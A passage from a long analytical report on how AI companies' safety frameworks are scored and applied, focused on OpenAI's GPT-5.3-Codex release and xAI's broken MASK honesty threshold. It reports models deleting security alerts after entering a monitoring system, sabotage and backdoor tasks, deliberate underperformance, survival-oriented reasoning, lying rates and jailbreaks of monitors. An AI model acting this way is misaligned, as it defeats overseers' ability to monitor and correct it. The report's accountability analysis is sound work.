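These scores are low partly because the researchers chose to apply a standard that older industries took decades to reach. The more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision on each subject from the twelve frameworks. That would triple the median score without requiring any new ideas. But for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five companies with the most capable models, and a company with less capable models may find it easy to write a bold promise that it doesn't expect to carry out soon.

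Defining tolerable risk was one of the weakest areas. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept. A complete one includes both an amount of harm and a probability, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies had published a complete one. Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the others scored below 10%.

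OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gave no probability. If a release could lead to an attack that kills 5,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths when the chance of the attack is one in a hundred, and 0.005 when it is one in a million. Both are risks of severe harm under OpenAI's definition, so an outsider can't tell from it which one OpenAI would accept.

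Thresholds and safeguards have the same problem. Many companies set a threshold at "meaningful uplift", where a model gives an attacker significant extra help, but don't specify how much help is meaningful. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels". xAI wrote that it might shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting no more than 1% of attempts get past them.

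Companies can set numerical thresholds for at least some dangers. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves AI is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could argue about what counts as a generation, but they would be arguing about dates and test results.

### From "will" to "may"

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were conducting their study, which let them compare the old and new wording. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" let vetted teams or government agencies see unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to "may notify".

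Google DeepMind had promised to keep updating its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through red-teaming and new threat analysis. In the next version of its framework, it committed to doing so only "if deemed necessary". It also replaced three named internal councils that had a role in oversight with an "appropriate governance function", and added a provision for justifying a release by how little risk the model adds to what competitors have already released.

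Some of these changes may be harmless. Committees merge and change their names, and a company can tighten its internal practice while trimming its public text. The change from "will" to "may" is harder to excuse. A company that says it "may notify" the police can't breach that commitment by failing to call them, so it no longer needs to interpret the wording loosely.

Neither company explained these changes well enough for outsiders to judge them. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, it published its reasons at length. That gave critics specific reasoning to respond to, though the new commitment was still weaker than the old one.

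Stelling and colleagues don't assume bad faith. Wording such as "may" is one reason they think the current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability. Part of the scoring therefore depends on what a reader values, and someone who wants companies to use frameworks to experiment with safety could fairly ignore the marks deducted for "may". But companies also cite their frameworks to reassure the public, and lawmakers have begun to treat them as commitments. A company can't reasonably ask people to rely on its framework as a promise and then defend vague wording by calling the framework an experiment.

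### The AI Safety Index and the pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' promises. The 37 indicators in its summer edition include user privacy, the treatment of whistleblowers, military use of AI and tests for dangerous capabilities. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

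The institute's grades are best read as the opinions of worried experts. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its website carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, whereas Wang's group and the SaferAI researchers both published a reason for every score.

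A company's silence affects its results here as well. The institute surveyed each company, and the four that didn't answer (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are also the bottom four in the ranking. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is closer to a political position than to a safety practice.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because the businesses that use those models add safety controls of their own. This may explain some of Mistral's grade, but not its failure to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

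The most important finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, is the Future of Life Institute's report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute says some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers argue that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anyone can check the reported changes against the old and new texts, and SaferAI researchers independently reached consistent findings for two of the four companies.

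The earlier pledges weren't especially firm either. Stelling and colleagues scored commitments to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate, and no company got more than 50%. Meta, for instance, had promised to stop only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excluded dangers that other tools already posed.

All four companies, or their parents, had also signed the Seoul text, which committed each company not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't bring the risk below its threshold. That promise had no exception for what competitors were doing. A company that now waits for its competitors before pausing is reading the promise loosely or has replaced it. A serious argument for the change is that one careful company's pause might do little except give a less careful company the lead, but this was equally true when they signed in May 2024.

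Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. The institute points out that each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The companies haven't specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. These details would be much easier to settle before a company has a model waiting for release.

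### Scores and deployment risk

Only four companies appear in all three exercises.

| | White House promises | Framework text | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

The companies rank in a fairly consistent order. Anthropic and OpenAI lead each time, which is some evidence that they promise and disclose more than the others. The scores themselves mean much less. Anthropic's 80% is measured against a minimum standard for keeping a vague promise, and its 34% against a standard modelled on nuclear power. Neither figure measures the share of the danger that Anthropic has dealt with.

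Scoring works well on what companies write. It can show that a threshold has no number, that a "will" has become a "may", or that ten companies have published nothing useful about protecting their model weights. Repeating the scoring with the same criteria can also show whether a company is gradually weakening its promises. The institute hopes that publishing grades will put reputational pressure on companies, and Axios reports that its chair claims the survey is already affecting their internal discussions. That pressure may improve companies' conduct or only their documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might write strong commitments mainly to look good.

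Scores and harm can change independently. Suppose Larkfield opens L4 to the public after limiting it to approved customers. In the earlier example, that raised the expected harm from $4 million to $16 million a year. Larkfield's score on the SaferAI criteria stays the same because its framework hasn't changed. If Larkfield instead publishes an account of the controls it already has on its weights, its score on the White House commitments goes up, even though the weights are no safer.

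The scores also don't measure how much danger a company has to manage. Anthropic has the best grade in the index, but its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Cohere had the worst of the twelve frameworks, but it isn't among the five companies with the most capable models. It is quite possible that the higher-scoring company adds more risk because its models are more capable.

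Wording still matters. A company with a clear threshold and an outside auditor should find it harder to release something dangerous than a company with neither. Stelling and colleagues suggest that bringing the typical framework up to the standard of the best existing provisions could make AI substantially safer, if better frameworks do reduce risk. That assumption is plausible, but none of the three exercises tested it, and Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence on whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Testing the assumption would require a record of the harms that investigators had traced to each company's models, and even a good record might not settle the question with only twelve frameworks to compare.

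## GPT-5.3-Codex: a condition added to the rule at release

SaferAI's reviewers ranked OpenAI's Preparedness Framework second of twelve. Its rule for models that OpenAI's own staff use is firmer than most, because OpenAI wrote "require" where other companies tend to write "may". In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that seemed to fall under this rule, without the safeguards the rule names. OpenAI said on the day of release that the rule had a further condition.

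### The framework in February 2026

The version then in force dated from April 2025. OpenAI promised clearer operational guidance in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It divides dangerous capabilities into two groups. It measures the three "tracked" capabilities, which include cybersecurity, before every major release. The "research" capabilities worry OpenAI, but it doesn't yet understand them well enough to track. They include long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

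A model reaches the "High" level in a tracked capability if it could significantly increase an existing danger. The level above, "Critical", is for dangers without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating an operation from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable security flaws.

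The consequences of a High rating depend on the capability. For AI that improves AI, OpenAI only has to tighten security. For biology, it also needs safeguards against misuse by customers. Cybersecurity is the only category that also triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. For "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI undertook in an appendix to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment".

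The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can overrule the group. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, but OpenAI named nobody to decide what an unclear safeguard rule means.

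The April 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI didn't rely on this clause for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the clause shows that OpenAI had considered how to lower a safeguard openly. OpenAI set no comparable conditions for reinterpreting a safeguard.

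### The release

OpenAI had warned on 10 December 2025 that its upcoming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so it had at least eight weeks to prepare them or correct the wording.

GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of cyber test: professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks across a mock network. OpenAI considered strong results on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. On the mock network it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the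 model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met its High threshold, but it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI deserves credit for this cautious reading of its own threshold.

Later in the card, OpenAI discussed use of the model by its own staff. It had been monitoring such use for five months, but asynchronously, so the system reviewed a model's actions afterward and couldn't stop them. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". It also acknowledged having no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line.

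OpenAI stated the new condition in a note at the end of that passage. It wrote that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

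### Two readings of the same table

The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework. The rule is in a table with columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI explained that a model with long-range autonomy that could also get past its sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

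| Passage in the framework | If High in cybersecurity is enough | If the model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards column | The only stated limit is "large-scale internal deployment" | Readers have to carry a second limit over from the risk column |
| "In conjunction with", in the risk column | Gives a reason for the rule | Limits the rule |
| A separate entry on long-range autonomy, proposing a misalignment report for models that are High in any tracked category | Extends protection to biology and self-improvement | Already covers autonomous cyber models, so the cyber rule adds little |
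| The appendix, where OpenAI may argue that a model lacks autonomy if tests show it | OpenAI can use this argument to satisfy the rule | The argument has no use, because a model without autonomy is already exempt |

OpenAI's reading has some support. The heading of the safeguards column describes the measures as "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that comes from a misaligned model depends on autonomy. If that risk is absent, the safeguard seems pointless. This may well be how the table was intended to be read.

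But the stricter reading wouldn't burden a harmless model with pointless safeguards, because the appendix already lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by establishing one or more of five claims. For example, it could show that the model reliably follows instructions, that OpenAI's oversight catches harmful actions in time, or that the model has no access to the systems it would need to cause harm. Another of the five is that the model can't act autonomously, and OpenAI suggested long-range autonomy tests as evidence for this. The stricter reading would require OpenAI to show that the model was harmless in this respect.

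The stricter reading requires OpenAI to have evidence that the model lacks long-range autonomy before going without the safeguards, while OpenAI's own reading lets it go without them unless it has evidence that the model is capable of such autonomy. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. In the same system card, it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it couldn't properly test for it.

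The two abilities also overlap, since a model that can automate a cyberattack from start to finish can do much of what OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy describes. They aren't identical, because a model could be High just for finding flaws, and long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. Still, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out end-to-end automation, which makes its confidence about autonomy harder to understand.

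The wording supports the stricter reading, because the sentence that states the rule has no autonomy condition, and adding one would make part of the appendix redundant. OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, but a company that publishes a rule so that outsiders can hold it to account can't expect them to know about a condition it didn't write down.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

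The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that makes such frameworks binding. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, who presented the Midas Project's findings, said the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

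The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through its full testing and governance process. It said that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

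The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one mock-network scenario, the model at first set off too many alarms to finish the attack. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. OpenAI wrote that the mock-network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

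On the other hand, when Irregular, a security company, gave the model multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from mistakes, the model solved none of them. In Irregular's other challenges, it often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to get it going again. One wouldn't expect this from a model that could run a serious attack alone, so OpenAI's experts may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

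Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other models during their training, for example by inserting backdoors. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, which gave OpenAI a reason to be careful with this kind of argument. The tasks were short, though, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage under realistic monitoring.

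If the stricter reading is correct, OpenAI probably broke its own rule. OpenAI could have argued that its internal use wasn't "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define. It didn't, and it described its monitoring of internal Codex use as a large-scale system. No authority has publicly settled the question. California's Attorney General, whose office enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan.

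### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI did apply the other set of safeguards, those against misuse by customers. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests and ran a two-stage monitor on conversations. It also tracked suspicious accounts and asked people who often used the riskiest features to verify their identity. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, while OpenAI delayed full API access, which would let programmers automate the model at scale.

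These safeguards had known gaps. Hired attackers spent 3,526 hours on the second stage of the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that got past it on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough, chiefly because such methods are hard to find and its account monitoring could still catch the people using them. OpenAI published the figures a critic would need to dispute that conclusion.

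Checking customers' identities doesn't protect against a misaligned model that OpenAI's own engineers use on the company's code, which is why the framework lists misuse and misalignment separately. OpenAI blurred this distinction in the card's introduction, where it wrote that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would have assumed that this meant all the safeguards.

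### Added risk and known harm

The danger that OpenAI described in the card is that a model working inside the company might copy itself out or sabotage research. For that to happen, the model would need the autonomy to carry it out, it would have to try, and it would have to succeed. As a rough estimate, the yearly chance is

$$P = a \times t \times s$$

where *a* is the chance that the model has enough autonomy, *t* the chance that such a model makes an attempt within a year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds.

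Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield uses L4 internally and puts *a* at 10% and *t* at 1%. If it only reviews events afterwards, *s* might be 50%, which makes the risk 1 in 2,000 a year. Safeguards that block harmful actions might reduce *s* to 5% and the risk to 1 in 20,000. A good autonomy test might let Larkfield lower *a* to 0.1%, which would cut the risk to 1 in 200,000 even without those safeguards. An autonomy exemption is therefore reasonable for a company with a good test. OpenAI had neither a robust test nor, by its own account, adequate monitoring.

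Its evidence that *t* was small is better. Internal monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment, and Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. The model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

There is no public evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex sabotaged OpenAI's research or escaped its controls, so this reading has caused no known harm. The added risk is harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it would have done under the stricter reading. It might have restricted the model's internal use, or delayed that use until its monitoring could block actions. It might also have made a case from the other claims in the appendix and changed very little.

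Later events make the risk look less theoretical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports on limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. This was a different model, and it probably needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. But the incident shows that tests can miss problems that later appear in internal use, and OpenAI had relied on proxy tests in February.

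In August, after an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI made continuous monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the new system halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The increase for GPT-5.3-Codex might have been quite different, but an increase of that size could give a company a reason to prefer the reading of the rule that doesn't require such safeguards.

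### The promised clarification

OpenAI's reason for the August 2026 rewrite, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), was that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, which would mean that the autonomy condition still exists only as a note in one model's system card.

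OpenAI has also published the undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under Californian law. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same definition of High cyber capability for the second of its three tiers, but OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" mitigations at that tier and specifies no misalignment safeguards. The February dispute couldn't arise under this document because it has no such rule to interpret.

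## Grok: a numerical threshold set aside

OpenAI could argue about what its rule meant partly because the rule was in words. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, set a numerical threshold in one of its rules, which said it would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half of the questions in a particular test. In August 2025, six days after the date on that rule, xAI reported that a coding model it was releasing had lied on 71.9% of the questions.

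### From draft to rule

xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. What xAI published that month was a draft for "future models not currently in development", with a promise to update it within three months. Where the honesty threshold should have been, xAI wrote "<X%" and suggested 50% as an example. It left similar blanks for virology and hacking, and for tests of whether a model values power or resists correction.

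The draft did not apply to xAI's next few releases. A data disclosure attached to a later version of the framework shows that the company began training both Grok 4 and its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in about September 2024 (xAI, 2025), so the draft would have exempted both.

The three months passed without an update. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The finished framework and Grok 4's model card are both dated 20 August.

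In the finished framework, xAI (2025) dropped the restriction to future models. Its criterion for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of honesty. xAI intended the threshold to limit the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It reasoned that a tendency to deceive could make loss of control more likely.

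xAI also removed from the draft the tests for power-seeking and resistance to correction, and the statement that safeguards are adequate only if a model's results are within the thresholds. It kept the statement that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

### How MASK separates a lie from a mistake

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,000 questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the mammoths neutrally in a separate conversation, where nothing pushes the model towards a lie. The answer it gives there counts as what it "believes".

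Finally, the tester compares the answers. A model has lied if it answers no to the neutral question but yes to the tourist. If it answers yes both times, it has made a mistake, which MASK doesn't count as dishonesty.

$$\text{dishonesty rate} = \frac{\text{questions where the model contradicts a consistent belief}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A model with a dishonesty rate of 45% can be honest on fewer than 55% of questions, because the remainder also includes refusals, evasions and questions on which the model has no consistent belief. Suppose Larkfield's L4 has a consistent belief on 800 of the 1,000 questions. Under pressure, it contradicts that belief 450 times, tells the truth 200 times and evades the question 150 times. Its dishonesty rate is 45%, which meets xAI's threshold, although it lies more than twice as often as it tells the truth.

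Grok 4 scored 43% with a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation) telling it to be honest. The model, which xAI already had on sale, therefore met the threshold comfortably. There is no sign that xAI set the threshold to suit the model, since it had suggested 50% in the draft six months earlier.

### Grok Code Fast 1

Programmers use Grok Code Fast 1 as an agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. According to its announcement, xAI had "quietly released" it a week earlier under the codename "sonic" and replaced it with new versions as feedback came in. The 71.9% is for the final version, so people were apparently using earlier versions before xAI ran the test it reported.

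xAI acknowledged in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, dated 26 August 2025, that the rate was higher than Grok 4's. It suggested that this might be partly because its safety training had taught the model to answer any request that didn't clearly express a prohibited intention. It gave three reasons for not worrying: the model was for coding, xAI didn't expect wide use of it as a general assistant, and it was weaker than Grok 4 at dual-use tasks, such as hacking and virology, where the same skill can help or harm.

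Grok Code Fast 1's weaker abilities are the best of these reasons. In its framework, xAI had noted that many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model good enough at hacking to copy itself between servers or prevent a shutdown. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of 40 hacking challenges, while Grok 4 solved 43%. A model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous, even if it lies. But xAI hadn't made its threshold depend on ability, though it could have written an exemption for weaker models into the framework the week before.

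The argument that this was a coding tool is less convincing. Few programmers ask their coding agent questions like the benchmark's, and xAI ran MASK through a plain chat interface without the tools the model normally uses. But Gallagher argues that agentic work carries more loss-of-control risk, if anything. A user can see and doubt a chatbot's false answer, whereas an agent might report that it ran a test it had skipped, and the user may never check. MASK doesn't test for that kind of lie, so the 71.9% result isn't direct evidence of it, but xAI reported no other honesty test that could have ruled it out.

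Another result in the same card is relevant to control. In tests where attackers tried to divert the model from its task, they succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

Even if few people would use the model as a general assistant, xAI itself noted that customers could, and gave this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests. An exemption for coding tools would also have become very broad by now. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company was pitching Grok 4.5, then its smartest model, more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. Cursor, the coding company that helped train the later Grok 4.7, describes that model similarly.

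xAI broke its rule as written. Its best defence would have been the passage about benefits, since a fast, cheap coding tool may be very useful. But xAI's example there was a model released to trusted parties because it would help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers, which is very different from a general commercial release. xAI didn't offer this defence, and in the card it mentioned neither the threshold nor the exception, whereas OpenAI had at least disclosed the condition it was adding for GPT-5.3-Codex.

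The number did make the problem easy to see, because anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. Deciding whether OpenAI had broken its rule was harder because it took a close reading of a table and an appendix.

There is no public evidence that the model's dishonesty caused serious harm. Holding to the threshold might not have delayed the release for long, judging by xAI's next model.

### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1

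Grok 4 Fast came out in September 2025 as a cheaper, quicker version of Grok 4, so xAI couldn't excuse it as a coding tool. Users can run it with or without a reasoning step before the answer. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI still judged the overall risk of loss of control low, and again didn't mention the threshold.

xAI had an easy way to lower the rates. Adding three sentences to the system prompt, telling the model to answer factual questions truthfully and not mislead the user, cut them to 21% and 54%. xAI wrote in one part of the card that it had implemented an honesty instruction, but in another that the deployed prompt contained none. It had stated in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive.

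Grok Code Fast 1 also reasons before it answers. If the same three sentences had cut its rate by the same proportion, it would have scored about 32% and passed. This is a rough guess, because models respond differently to instructions. That possibility makes the breach look more careless, because compliance may have taken so little effort, but it also makes the threshold look weaker, because a company could meet it by changing only the model's instructions.

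xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, the reasoning version, and 46% for the non-reasoning version. (The 49% is the share of lies, though Gallagher calls it an honesty rate.) Both rates are below 50%, so xAI complied on this point.

A score of 49% is weak evidence that the model would lie less than half the time on other questions of the same kind. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is

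$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

so the plausible range runs from about 46% to 52%. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower more than a quarter of the time. A company could exploit this. If Larkfield had five versions of L4, all with a true rate of 50%, and tested each on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, the chance that at least one scored 49% or lower would be about 80%. Nothing suggests that xAI picked Grok 4.1 in this way, and after releasing two models that scored above the line it had little reason to.

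The increase since Grok 4, from 43% to 49%, is harder to attribute to chance because it is nearly three times its standard error. xAI nevertheless wrote that training the model to be honest reduces its rate of lying. That may be true compared with the same model before that training, but a reader wouldn't conclude that from the table. The rate of sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. xAI had named sycophancy as another loss-of-control concern but had set no threshold for it.

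xAI gave preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users between 1 and 14 November, before the card's date of 17 November. The card gives no separate scores for those versions.

xAI's other numerical threshold left more room for interpretation. It promised that its systems would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This looks like an exception to Stelling and colleagues' finding that no company had a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI didn't specify whether the questions would include attempts to trick the system. For Grok 4.1, the filter on incoming requests missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked directly and 20% when they added such an attempt. The model might still have refused some of those, so the 20% doesn't prove a breach. It does mean that xAI's compliance could depend on a choice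 it had left open.

### Whether the benchmark measures the danger

The loss of control that worries researchers involves a model that hides its own aims from the people in charge. In MASK, the model mostly lies because someone has given it a role or a reason to lie, which is closer to obedience than to scheming. A high score may therefore show only that the model plays the roles it is given. A low score gives little reassurance, because a model that was hiding its aims might behave honestly throughout, especially if it recognised the test. xAI conceded in its framework that models may act differently when they can tell they are being tested.

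Even if MASK measured the right thing, 50% would be a strange threshold, because a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would still meet it.

xAI's later results support some of these doubts. For Grok 4.20, released in 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, and suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement. In the same card, xAI blamed better instruction-following for a new weakness. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. So the change that may have improved the honesty score also made the model easier to misuse.

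That card also includes better tests for loss of control, though xAI attached no threshold to them. xAI placed the model in detailed scenarios, where it acted against the company 4% of the time, down from 12% for Grok 4. It also gave outside evaluators an early version to examine for deception and scheming.

By the summer of 2026 the company, now trading as SpaceXAI, had changed how it scored MASK. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called MASK-Rectified, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that this test no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. The correction is reasonable, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may not be trying to deceive anyone, but someone has to decide when role-play is obvious. The Grok 4.6 card also gives no scores under the old method, so the new figures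 can't be compared with the 71.9%.

If role-play accounted for most of that 71.9%, releasing Grok Code Fast 1 probably added little danger, even though it broke the rule. It would also mean that xAI's only numerical safeguard against loss of control relied on a measurement of something other than that risk.

### The later versions

On 30 December 2025, xAI reissued the framework under a new name and said that it complied with SB 53. It kept the MASK threshold word for word, as well as the passage about benefits. It added that before using a model extensively inside the company, it would review dangers such as the model evading oversight.

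Days later, people were using Grok on X to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The tests listed in the December framework cover virology, weapons knowledge, laboratory protocols, hacking, honesty and sycophancy, but not image generation. For misuse, xAI focused on catastrophes causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A model could have met every threshold and still produced the images, so the episode is evidence of a gap in the framework's coverage rather than a loose reading of the MASK rule.

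The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits MASK and the two numerical limits. Instead, xAI (2026) promises to proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable" after reviewing unnamed benchmarks and undefined risk tiers. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The only reason xAI gave for the revision is that its approach may change as it gains experience.

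The new rule is broader than the old one. It covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, and it treats cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation as separate risks. Because MASK revealed so little about loss of control, a careful judgement based on several kinds of evidence could also be safer than the old numerical threshold. But the new rule lacks the single model-card figure that let outsiders check the old one.

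In August 2026, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. The published framework contains no figures for those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a virology test. xAI's first draft had suggested a limit of 15% on that test but did not make clear whether the limit applied before or after safeguards.

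## Gemini: which releases count as a new model

A threshold only helps if the company tests the model it is about to release. Companies update their models every few months, and running every test on every update would be slow and expensive, so a framework has to specify which updates need new tests. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is one of nine companies whose frameworks cover this, by METR's count. Critics have twice accused Google of releasing a much more capable model without a safety report. Google defended the first release by calling it "experimental" and the second by saying it had already tested the underlying model.

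### Gemini 2.5 Pro

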